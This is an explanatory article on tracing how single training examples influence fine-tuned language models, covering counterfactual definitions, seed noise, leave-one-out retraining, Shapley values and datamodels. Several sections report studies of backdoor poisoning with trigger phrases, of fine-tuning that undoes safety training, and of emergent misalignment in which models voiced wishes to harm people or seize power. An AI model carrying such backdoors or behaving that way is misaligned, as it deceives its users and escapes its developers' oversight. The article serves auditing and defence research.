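# Tracing the influence of single training examples on fine-tuned language models

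## What does it mean to say that one training example influenced a fine-tuned model?

Data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a chosen output or behaviour of a machine learning model. For language models, a natural stage to attempt this is fine-tuning, when a developer takes a model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples. If the resulting assistant starts to give dangerous advice, the developer will want to know which of those examples caused this. The meaning of "caused" is not obvious here, and defining it precisely requires some facts about how fine-tuning works.

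### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. After pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, the model mostly continues the text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which a model at this stage may follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer instead. The developer collects pairs of prompts and desired responses, then trains the model to produce each response given its prompt.

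Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ the losses add up over the response:

$$\ell(x,y;\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The prompt's tokens contribute nothing to the sum. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning on open datasets, writes this as a factor of one for response tokens and zero for all others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to write the assistant's reply and does not need to predict the user's question. This matters when searching a dataset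 for examples that caused bad behaviour, because an ugly prompt with a good response trains the model towards the good response.

The gradient of an example's loss is the direction in which that loss changes fastest as the parameters change. At each optimiser step the training program takes a small batch of examples, adds up their gradients and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way:

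$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z_i;\theta_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch and the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the distance. (Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also keeps running averages of earlier gradients and rescales the step with them.) Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned models on 5,900 examples in batches of 16, going through the data once. That makes 369 steps, and each example takes part directly in exactly one of them. Its gradient depends on where the earlier batches had left the parameters, and every later step starts from a point that it helped to set.

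Many of these experiments use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* to reduce the compute and memory that fine-tuning needs. The method keeps the original parameters fixed and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a parameter matrix $W_0$. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so the model is initially unchanged. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the trainable share can be as little as 0.01% of the total.

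A random number generator sets the initial values of $A$ and the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes the generator's output. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models.

### Influence as a counterfactual

A claim that an example influenced a model is a claim about a second model, the one that training would have produced had the example been missing. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, set out a convenient notation for this. Take a pool of $n$ training examples and describe a dataset by a list $w$ of $n$ weights. A weight of one means that the example counts as usual, a weight of zero leaves it out, and a weight of one half halves its loss. The training procedure $A$ (no relation to the LoRA matrix) turns $w$ into a trained model $A(w)$. Everything else about the run belongs to $A$, including the learning rate and the pretrained model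 from which it starts. A measurement $\phi$ turns a model into a single number, such as its loss on some particular answer. Put together:

$$f(w) = \phi(A(w))$$

The leave-one-out effect of example $i$ is then

$$\Delta_i = f(\mathbf{1} - e_i) - f(\mathbf{1})$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the list of all ones and $e_i$ has a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. If $\phi$ is the loss on an answer, a positive $\Delta_i$ means that the answer became less likely once the example was gone, so the example had been holding it up.

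An influence score is a method's numerical estimate of that effect for one example, usually computed without retraining. Researchers differ on what the sign of the score means. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, take a positive score to mean that the example reinforces the behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, use the sign of the change that the intervention causes, so an example that supports a behaviour has a negative influence when the intervention is removal.

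The seed makes the definition ambiguous. If the seed varies, $f(w)$ differs from run to run, sometimes by more than the effect of one example, so $\Delta_i$ only makes sense as an average over runs. If the seed is fixed, $\Delta_i$ describes one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom separate these two cases. A developer planning the next training run wants the average, while an auditor investigating one misbehaving model may well want to know how that model would have turned out without the example, given the same starting values and data order.

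Removing an example and retraining is also only one possible counterfactual. Another is to train on one more example and measure what changes. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) fine-tuned the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3 on one sentence at a time and recorded how its loss on other sentences changed. Li and colleagues took an image classifier simple enough for near-exact calculation and ranked its training examples twice, once by the effect of a single extra gradient step and once by the effect of slightly changing an example's weight and fully re-optimising the model. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Two methods can therefore give different most influential examples and both be correct, because they measure different effects. Someone deciding what to delete from a dataset needs a method that estimates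 the effect of removal.

### Resemblance, support and cause

A training example may resemble the model's output, support what the output says, or have caused the output through training, and these three properties are easily confused. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) calls a source that supports an output corroborative and one that caused it contributive. The paper points out that corroboration doesn't depend on the model, because the same sources would support the same sentence if a different model produced it. A source is contributive only relative to a particular training run.

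An invented case shows how much the three can differ. A garden centre fine-tunes an assistant on 100 prompt and response pairs. A customer asks, "Can I pour leftover weedkiller down the drain?", and the assistant replies, "Yes, that's fine." The owner takes this reply as the query (the output whose origin is in question) and lets $\phi$ be the summed token loss on it. After training on all 100 pairs, the loss is 0.90, which gives the reply a probability of 41%. The owner then retrains the model with one pair left out at a time, averaging over enough seeds to get steady figures.

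| Pair left out | Content | Loss on the reply | Probability of the reply | $\Delta_i$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | "Can I pour leftover paint down the drain?" "No, take it to the recycling centre." | 0.80 | 45% | −0.10 |
| 47 | A product note: small amounts of diluted weedkiller may go down the drain | 0.95 | 39% | +0.05 |
| 48 | The same advice in other words | 0.94 | 39% | +0.04 |
| 83 | "Can I leave the greenhouse heater on overnight?" "Yes, that's fine." | 2.10 | 12% | +1.20 |

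A search for similar text returns pair 12, which teaches the opposite, and deleting it makes the bad reply slightly more likely. A search for support returns pairs 47 and 48. Deleting either one has almost no effect because the other remains, but deleting both might raise the loss to 1.60. Leave-one-out effects therefore do not simply add up, and a small effect doesn't prove that an example is harmless. Pair 83 has the largest single effect, although it has nothing to do with weedkiller. It is the only response in the set that opens with a flat yes, and the assistant learned to open that way from it.

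These distinctions also arise in real systems. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for word-for-word matches with a model's response and returns them in under five seconds on average. They warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the term "training data attribution" more loosely, for a feature that retrieves training passages by their similarity to the model's internal representation of the output.

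Tests with planted look-alikes show most clearly how badly resemblance can mislead. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, including poisoned examples that paired a trigger with a wrong answer in one kind of context. The look-alikes contained the same trigger in harmless contexts, with correct answers. Ranking examples by representation similarity (how close their internal activations are to those of the query) found poisoned examples far better than chance, but it also flagged 21% of the harmless look-alikes, compared with 10% for random selection.

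The training passages that state a fact can differ from those that cause a model to produce it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced factual answers of a model with 8 billion parameters. BM25, a classical keyword search that does not use the model, was better than their gradient-based method at finding passages that state the fact. The gradient-based method was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the answer when the model took one more training step on them. Many of those passages never mention the fact and only strengthen general expectations, for instance about which names are common. The extra step at the end of training was a stand-in for removing the passages, which was impractical to test. The gap between stating a fact and influencing the answer narrowed as models grew and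 trained for longer.

Influence is also harder to define when several training examples state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught Qwen3.5-4B facts about invented functions, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it. When one document states a fact, the document that supports the model's answer is also the one that caused it. When fifty do, they cause the answer together, but removing any one of them would probably change little. Their main score is the share of supporting documents that a method ranks at the top, so it measures how well the method finds the whole group, not the effect of removing a single document.

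A training example can look harmful without contributing much to a model's harmful behavior. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on career advice that was all bad, and it gave misaligned answers to about 45% of test questions, most of them on other subjects. Removing the 20% of examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, a modest drop that held over twelve training runs.

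### Why the measurement is usually a loss

The garden centre's owner cares about bad safety advice in general but measured the loss on one three-word reply. Nearly all attribution work makes a similar substitution. Most methods need the gradient of $\phi$, so $\phi$ has to change smoothly with the parameters. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition. The loss on a fixed text changes smoothly, and computing it takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. A tendency to flatter users shows up only when the model writes many answers and somebody grades them, and the choice of each token is a discrete step with no gradient.

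A drawback of using loss to measure influence is that it depends on exact wording. Worledge and colleagues imagine a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, but would say 3,475,000 metres if a certain source were removed from its training data. The loss on the original string could change a great deal even though the claim is the same. They propose asking whether the new output still supports the old claim. This is closer to what people mean by influence, but it requires actually retraining the model so that someone can read its output. Kowal and colleagues add that no single string captures a trait such as sycophancy, because a sycophantic reply can take many forms, and that a query built on one string tends to retrieve training examples with similar surface features.

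Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of $\phi$ matters. They corrupted some of their science examples by changing the answer and others by swapping in an explanation that did not fit, then tested how well several attribution methods found each kind. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For wrong answers, a $\phi$ based on the answer token alone scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while the loss on the explanation scored between 0.11 and 0.13. The order reversed for wrong explanations, where one method that compares gradients scored 0.60 with the explanation loss and 0.24 with the model's margin in favour of the answer. The model and the data were the same each time. A statement that an example was influential is therefore incomplete unless it specifies $\phi$, and when an audit finds nothing, the fault could lie with the measurement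 as easily as with the method. Paulo and colleagues built $\phi$ from graded samples of a behaviour, which takes more computation and makes the result depend on the grader.

### Why small fine-tuning sets are the favourable case

The simplest possible model is a single number fitted to $n$ numbers by least squares, which is their average. If 100 numbers average 5, removing a 10 lowers the average to about 4.95. If 10,000 numbers average 5, the same removal lowers it to 4.9995. Deng and colleagues make the general point in their derivation of influence functions that when training minimises an average loss, removing one of $n$ examples changes that example's weight by $1/n$. This doesn't determine how much a language model changes, because it can respond far more sharply than an average. Still, one pair in 100 has much more weight than one document among the 3.2 billion used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct,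 the largest model that OLMoTrace covers.

The second advantage is that someone can check an example's influence by retraining the model without it. Chang and colleagues ruled out such leave-one-out tests for pretraining because even one full run is expensive. Matelsky and colleagues could fine-tune a separate model for every example because each run was so short. For the garden centre, leaving out one of the 100 pairs at a time, with ten seeds for each, would take 1,000 short runs, plus ten on the full set, which is tedious but feasible. A small set that one person has written or checked is also less likely to contain fifty examples that teach the same thing.

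Fine-tuning datasets vary widely in size, however. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the instruction data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, at about 10,000 examples and that for the open model Tülu 3 at about a million. Single examples already have little effect in datasets well below those sizes. Paulo and colleagues deleted a random fifth of their 5,900 examples, and the rate of misaligned answers barely changed. Their results also show how much an example's influence depends on the model being fine-tuned. Influence scores from one model family helped to filter the data for another, but less well than scores from the model that would be trained on it.

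## How few examples does it take to change a fine-tuned model's behaviour?

Paulo and colleagues could discard a fifth of their data with little effect, yet other researchers have found that ten examples can undo a chat model's safety training and that a single example can restore it. These results are compatible because the experiments with few examples either use them as the whole training set or show the model one example many times. Neither design shows that one example, seen once among thousands, can determine how a model behaves, the claim that matters most to an auditor looking for a single example responsible for a behaviour.

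### A few examples together

The best-known result comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, in five passes over the data. They gave each model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. After training on ten examples, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama. The ten-example Llama run took only five optimiser steps. With fifty examples, Llama's share rose to 80.3%, and using a hundred did not increase it further.

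Each of these ten examples made up a tenth of the training data, and all of them trained the model to comply. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safety examples, most of them refusals of harmful requests, the rate reached 23.0%, compared with 91.8% for the harmful examples alone.

Ordinary data offers much less protection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest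 model's training tokens. The researchers tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the number needed could still vary between 100 and 250 as models grow.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, showing it each example once. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the model to answer more than 80% of triggered prompts in German, whether the whole training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are less than 0.1% of the largest set. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved similarly when the backdoor made it comply with harmful requests.

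If 50 to 90 examples raise the success rate from about zero to 80%, each accounts for roughly one or two percentage points on average. An example could matter more near the number at which the backdoor starts to work, but results also varied more between runs there, so Souly and colleagues added extra runs.

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone for ten passes, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and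 to none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model attributes an amount $a$ of the German habit to the number task and an amount $b$ to the name Michael. The poisoned lists always contain both the task and the name, so they determine only the sum $a + b$, and training tends to attribute the habit to the task. The test questions don't involve number lists, so the habit doesn't appear in the answers. The clean lists contain the task without the habit, so adding them pushes $a$ towards zero and the habit is attributed entirely to the name.

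A minimum number of poisoned examples is still needed. In another of their experiments, Gemma-3-4b-it took on a nineteenth-century persona in 77.3% of its answers to Michael after training on 600 obsolete bird names and 20,000 current ones. When 100 names in a training set of the same total size were obsolete, it did so in 7.7% of them.

This qualifies the finding that the number of examples needed is nearly constant, because the fine-tuning sets of Souly and colleagues always included examples without the trigger, which supplied the contrast. It also complicates attribution. The clean number lists helped cause the German answers, since the behaviour disappears without them, yet nobody reading them would find anything wrong. Testing the poisoned lists alone would not have revealed a problem either.

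### One example, many times

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, first corrupted several chat models with 100 harmful examples each. They then trained each model on a single refusal for ten passes. The refusal answered a question about bypassing security checks with a short apology and advice to follow the guidelines. Attack success, here the share of harmful test requests with which a model complied, changed as follows:

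| Model | Before corruption | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal, ten passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The models stayed useful after the repair, which matters because a model that refuses everything would also score zero. When Llama had learned to write database queries alongside the harmful examples, its score on that task fell from 97.3 to 97.1 after the repair. The repair worked about as well on models corrupted with 1,000 harmful examples. It also worked on GPT-4.1, but with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

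Zhang and colleagues chose their refusal by an automated search over 256 candidates, so it is not a typical example. Less suitable refusals still eliminated most of the compliance with harmful requests. On a corrupted Llama-2 model that complied with 95.2% of these requests, a refusal to write malware lowered the rate to 16.4%, and a refusal to give personal financial advice lowered it to 15.2%.

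Their explanation is that refusals all push the model in much the same direction. They broke the gradient of one refusal into its main directions and compared these with the main directions of the average gradient over the candidate set. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, three general refusals scored between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the model. The example may also have worked mostly by reviving safety training that the corruption had suppressed. That would fit the final rates in the table, where Mistral and Qwen ended up slightly below their original rates but well short of zero.

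A single repeated example can also have unintended effects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, wrote 1,320 short, strange texts and inserted each into a separate training run, as one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. One text linked the feeling of joy to the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model was also more likely to call polluted water, sand or human skin vermilion. When a text appeared only once every 20 batches, three appearances were enough for the pattern to appear.

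The measure is the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme. This makes it so sensitive that a word that rises from one chance in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100, even though a user would still almost never see it.

### Emergent misalignment appears late in training

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or seize power. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked after seeing results, and 6% on 48 questions that they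 had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. The training set had 5,400 code examples, and each open model saw every example once, over about 40 optimiser steps. They trained a twin of each model on secure code, and counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than its twin on 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as deception and power. GPT-4o became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with one.

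The harm usually came after the lesson. By step 8, when DeepSeek-V3.1 had seen about 1,000 examples, it had acquired at least 93% of the insecure-coding skill and its other answers were not measurably worse than its twin's. Seven combinations of model and seed became misaligned by the end. Stopping each at the last checkpoint without a significant difference kept 93% of the task learning on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven. (A small effect could, of course, go undetected at such a checkpoint.)

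Misalignment was harder to avoid when models were trained on bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average when they were less than 40% of the way to learning the task, and no stopping point prevented this while keeping 90% of the learning. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to subject matter, since reckless advice to patients is already close to the test's questions about harm. The bad career advice used by Paulo and colleagues is probably more like bad medical advice than insecure code.

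The code experiment used each example only once, so stopping early reduced both the number of training steps and the number of examples seen. This makes attribution ambiguous, because the examples in the later batches may have had no special content, and an auditor might blame them for an effect that was due only to their position in the training order.

### Learning rate, repetition and what the model already knew

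A short calculation shows why these three things matter. If the model takes one small step on example $z$, the measured quantity $\phi$ changes by roughly

$$\phi(\theta_{t+1}) - \phi(\theta_t) \approx -\eta_t\, \nabla_\theta \phi(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ multiplies the effect, and every repetition adds another term of this form. The example's gradient depends on what the model already knew. For each response token, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for that token is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. The derivative is therefore close to zero for a token with a probability of 0.99 and close to its maximum size of 1 for an unexpected token.

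In experiments, training examples have more effect at higher learning rates, but the effect does not grow in proportion to the rate. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default without changing the training data. The gap in alignment scores between the insecure model and its comparison model shrank by 76.5%, while the insecure model kept 97.7% of its task performance. The same dataset can therefore be dangerous or fairly harmless depending on the learning rate.

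The number of passes over the training data matters most when there are few examples. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ten conversations in which the assistant adopts an absolutely obedient persona, with no harmful content in any of them. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst grade rose from 7.3% after three passes to 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama-2's share was already 54.2% after three passes and levelled off at around 70%. With 100 openly harmful examples, the number of passes made little difference.

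The order of the data also matters. When Souly and colleagues put the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples afterwards reduced attack success on Llama to nearly zero. The refusal in Zhang and colleagues' study came last, so there were no later examples to weaken its effect.

Sun and colleagues found that the probability a model gave a text's keyword before training on the text predicted how far the text would spill over. Spillover was common when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that. To test whether the link was causal, they rewrote the 48 worst texts so that the surprise built up gradually and the keyword became easier to predict. This reduced the typical spillover score by 75% in Google's PaLM-2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama.

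The size of the gradient can't fully explain that threshold, because $p - 1$ is practically the same at probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. The difference could arise because a rarer word's probability has to rise further before the model has learned it. But spillover rose along with memorisation only in PaLM-2, and Sun and colleagues say they still don't understand the mechanism.

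### One example among thousands

None of these experiments removed one example from a training set of thousands and retrained the model. For broad behaviours, the indirect evidence suggests that a single example has little effect. Souly and colleagues' backdoors needed dozens of examples that all taught the same thing, and so did the bird-name persona. The poisoned science questions that Li and colleagues mixed with harmless ones also came in groups. Zhang and colleagues' single refusal example had a large effect, but the model trained on nothing else for ten steps.

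The claim is more plausible for narrow measurements, such as whether the model can repeat an obscure fact that appears in only one training example.

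## How is the effect of removing an example measured, and how much of it is chance?

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for each of $n$ examples with $R$ seeds takes $R$ runs on the full set and another $R$ for each omission, or $(n+1)R$ in all. For the 5,900 pieces of bad career advice that Paulo and colleagues used, ten seeds would require 59,010 runs. Researchers reduce the number of runs by testing a small sample of the examples or by removing many at once.

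### Leave-one-out retraining in practice

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared the method of that name, which computes influence scores from compressed gradients, with LoGRA, an earlier method of the same kind. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 Wikipedia passages. They then measured the effect of removing each of 50 passages, which they had picked at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 runs. Testing all 1,024 passages this way would have taken 51,250 runs.

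The queries were 487 held-out passages. For each query, the measured effect of a removal was the rise in the query's loss, averaged over the seeds, and a positive influence score predicted such a rise. The researchers ranked the 50 passages by measured effect and by influence score, then compared the two rankings by their Spearman correlation, which is 1 when rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation over queries was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. The 95% intervals (0.385 to 0.408 and 0.353 to 0.377) don't overlap, but they reflect only the choice of queries, and a different 50 passages might give different figures.

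Both methods therefore predict the effect of removing a single passage better than chance, at least for a small model and a small dataset. But at a correlation of 0.4, the passage with the highest score will often not be the one whose removal has the largest effect.

Leave-one-out tests can also be too noisy to rank the methods they compare. *RL-IF* (2026) describes one in a small grid game for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. With 256 retraining runs, the average correlations for three methods were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.69. The first two had standard errors of about 0.16 across seeds, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance.

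### How far the seed alone can move a result

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to fine-tune a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters on some 60,000 examples of reasoning in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy on Greek test questions was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured until then.

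They worked out how many runs it would take to detect a real difference. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds and a true difference of $\Delta$, the number of seeds needed on each side is about

$$R \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

for a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Their $\sigma$ was 4.4 points, so a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 seeds and one of 3.2 points needs about 40. By the same formula, an example worth a tenth of a point would need about 41,000 runs with it and as many without.

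Some measurements were more stable. In all three runs, practically all of the reasoning was in Greek, and its typical length stayed between 132 and 152 words. How much chance affects an attribution result therefore depends on the measurement $\phi$ as well as the model and the data.

The formula assumes that the runs on each side are independent. Pairing them is much cheaper. If two runs share a seed and their outcomes have a correlation of $c$ across seeds, the variance of the difference is

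$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{difference}) = 2\sigma^2(1-c)$$

With $c = 0.9$, the experiment needs a tenth as many seeds, and the average effect stays the same. Li, Le and colleagues paired their runs this way. Within each seed, every model had the same starting values and saw the remaining passages in the same batches. When they removed a passage, its batch shrank from eight passages to seven and the other batches stayed the same. If later passages had moved up to fill the gap, every later batch would have changed too, and the measured effect would have included the effect of that reshuffling.

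### One trained model or the average over many

Pairing also makes it possible to ask about a single model. For seed $s$, the leave-one-out effect is

$$\Delta_i^{(s)} = f(\mathbf{1}-e_i;\,s) - f(\mathbf{1};\,s)$$

and the average effect is the mean of this over seeds. Suppose that removing one of the garden centre's pairs raises the loss on the weedkiller reply by 0.30 with one seed and lowers it by 0.20 with another. If those were the only two seeds, the average effect would be 0.05. None of the three numbers is a measurement error. If the computation is fully deterministic, the figure of 0.30 will come out again every time somebody repeats the pair of runs.

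The effect measured for one seed applies to the assistant trained with that seed, and MAGIC estimates it by differentiating through the training run. The average effect across seeds better predicts what a new run would do without the pair. An example can cause one model's bad behaviour but have so little effect on average that deleting it before a new run would hardly be worthwhile.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that when training is random, an attribution method should aim to predict the whole distribution of retrained models rather than any single one. This suits dataset design, but it doesn't answer the question an incident investigator would ask first, which is how an example affected the particular model involved.

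### When examples can replace each other

More seeds do not help with redundancy. Suppose that a dataset contains two near-copies of an example, and that either one is enough to produce a behaviour. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be 1 if the copy is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, write such a case as

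$$v = z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2$$

where $v$ is 1 if the behaviour appears. With both copies present, $v = 1$. Removing either one leaves $v$ at 1, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0, but removing both brings $v$ down to 0, an effect of 1. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the general version in an idealised setting: if every example has at least one perfect substitute, all leave-one-out effects are exactly zero. In a toy dataset of eight points, *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) likewise found that only the one point without neighbours had any leave-one-out value.

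Training on one example alone, as Matelsky and colleagues did with Phi-3 in 2024, can have the opposite problem of overstating the example's effect. Each of the two near-copies would show its full effect of 1 in such a test, because the other copy is absent. The method takes only $n$ runs, and chance affects the results little because there is no data order to vary. Matelsky and colleagues used it to find that learning "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" made "A is bigger than C" no more likely than its reverse.

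The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward among players, lies between these extremes. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Sh}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The sum runs over every subset $S$ of the data without example $i$, and each term is the change in value from adding $i$ to $S$. For the two copies, adding the first to an empty set contributes 1 and adding it to a set that holds the second contributes 0, so each copy gets one half. In a group of $m$ perfect substitutes, each example gets $1/m$ of the group's value.

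Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a trained model for each of the $2^n$ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou approximate them by adding the examples one at a time in random orders and stopping when further additions hardly change the model's performance. They also looked for mislabelled examples in three datasets by inspecting those with the lowest values first. Inspecting by Shapley value found the errors fastest in all three. Inspecting by leave-one-out value worked reasonably well for a logistic regression but was about as good as random inspection for the other two models.

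Papers disagree about whether equal shares are fair. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) favours Shapley values for paying copyright owners, partly because leave-one-out would give the owners of duplicated material almost nothing. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that, under Shapley values, someone who merely copies another person's data would collect half of the payment.

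Shapley values pose a different problem for an auditor, because they divide the credit for what happened and do not predict the effect of a deletion. If a behaviour appears only when both of two examples are present, so that $v = z_1 z_2$, the Shapley values are again one half each, although deleting either example now removes the behaviour completely. The values can also hide an attack, since an attacker who plants a hundred interchangeable copies of a poisoned example reduces each copy's share to a hundredth.

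### Testing on random subsets

A datamodel approaches the problem from the side of prediction. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained many models on random subsets of a dataset, recorded each model's output on a chosen query, and fitted a linear regression from the list of included examples to the output:

$$g(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

The weight $\theta_i$ is the example's estimated contribution. This method uses training runs far more efficiently than leave-one-out, because every run provides information about every example and the same models can be reused for all queries. It still takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of the data. At 17 seconds each, these runs would take about 59 days on one GPU. The same number of ten-minute fine-tuning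 runs would take nearly six years.

The fitted datamodels predicted the average outputs of models trained on new random halves of the training set with a correlation above 0.99. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images selected using the datamodels (0.4% of the data) made the classifier wrong. Removing a small group of examples from a large dataset can therefore change a prediction even when removing any single one would not.

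A linear datamodel can't describe redundancy exactly. Fitted to random halves, the two near-copies would each get a weight of one half, with these results:

| Copies in the training set | True value | Linear prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

The predictions are off by a quarter every time, but their correlation with the true values is still 0.82. Heidari and colleagues fitted models that allow for interactions between groups of training examples. When they fine-tuned on factual associations, these models explained 66.8% of the variation between subsets, compared with 57.9% for a linear datamodel. The gain was much larger on an artificial reasoning task that they designed to contain strong interactions.

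The same kind of experiment can test any other attribution method. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) names two mainstream tests, the leave-one-out correlation and the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. To compute the LDS, the tester draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data and retrains on each. With $\tau_i$ as the method's score for example $i$, signed so that a positive score raises the output, and $\bar f(S_m)$ as the average output after retraining,

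$$\mathrm{LDS} = \operatorname{Spearman}_{m}\Big(\sum_{i \in S_m}\tau_i,\; \bar f(S_m)\Big)$$

averaged over queries. A typical version, from *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), uses 100 random halves. Because the LDS compares only rankings, a method can score well while greatly over- or underestimating the size of every effect.

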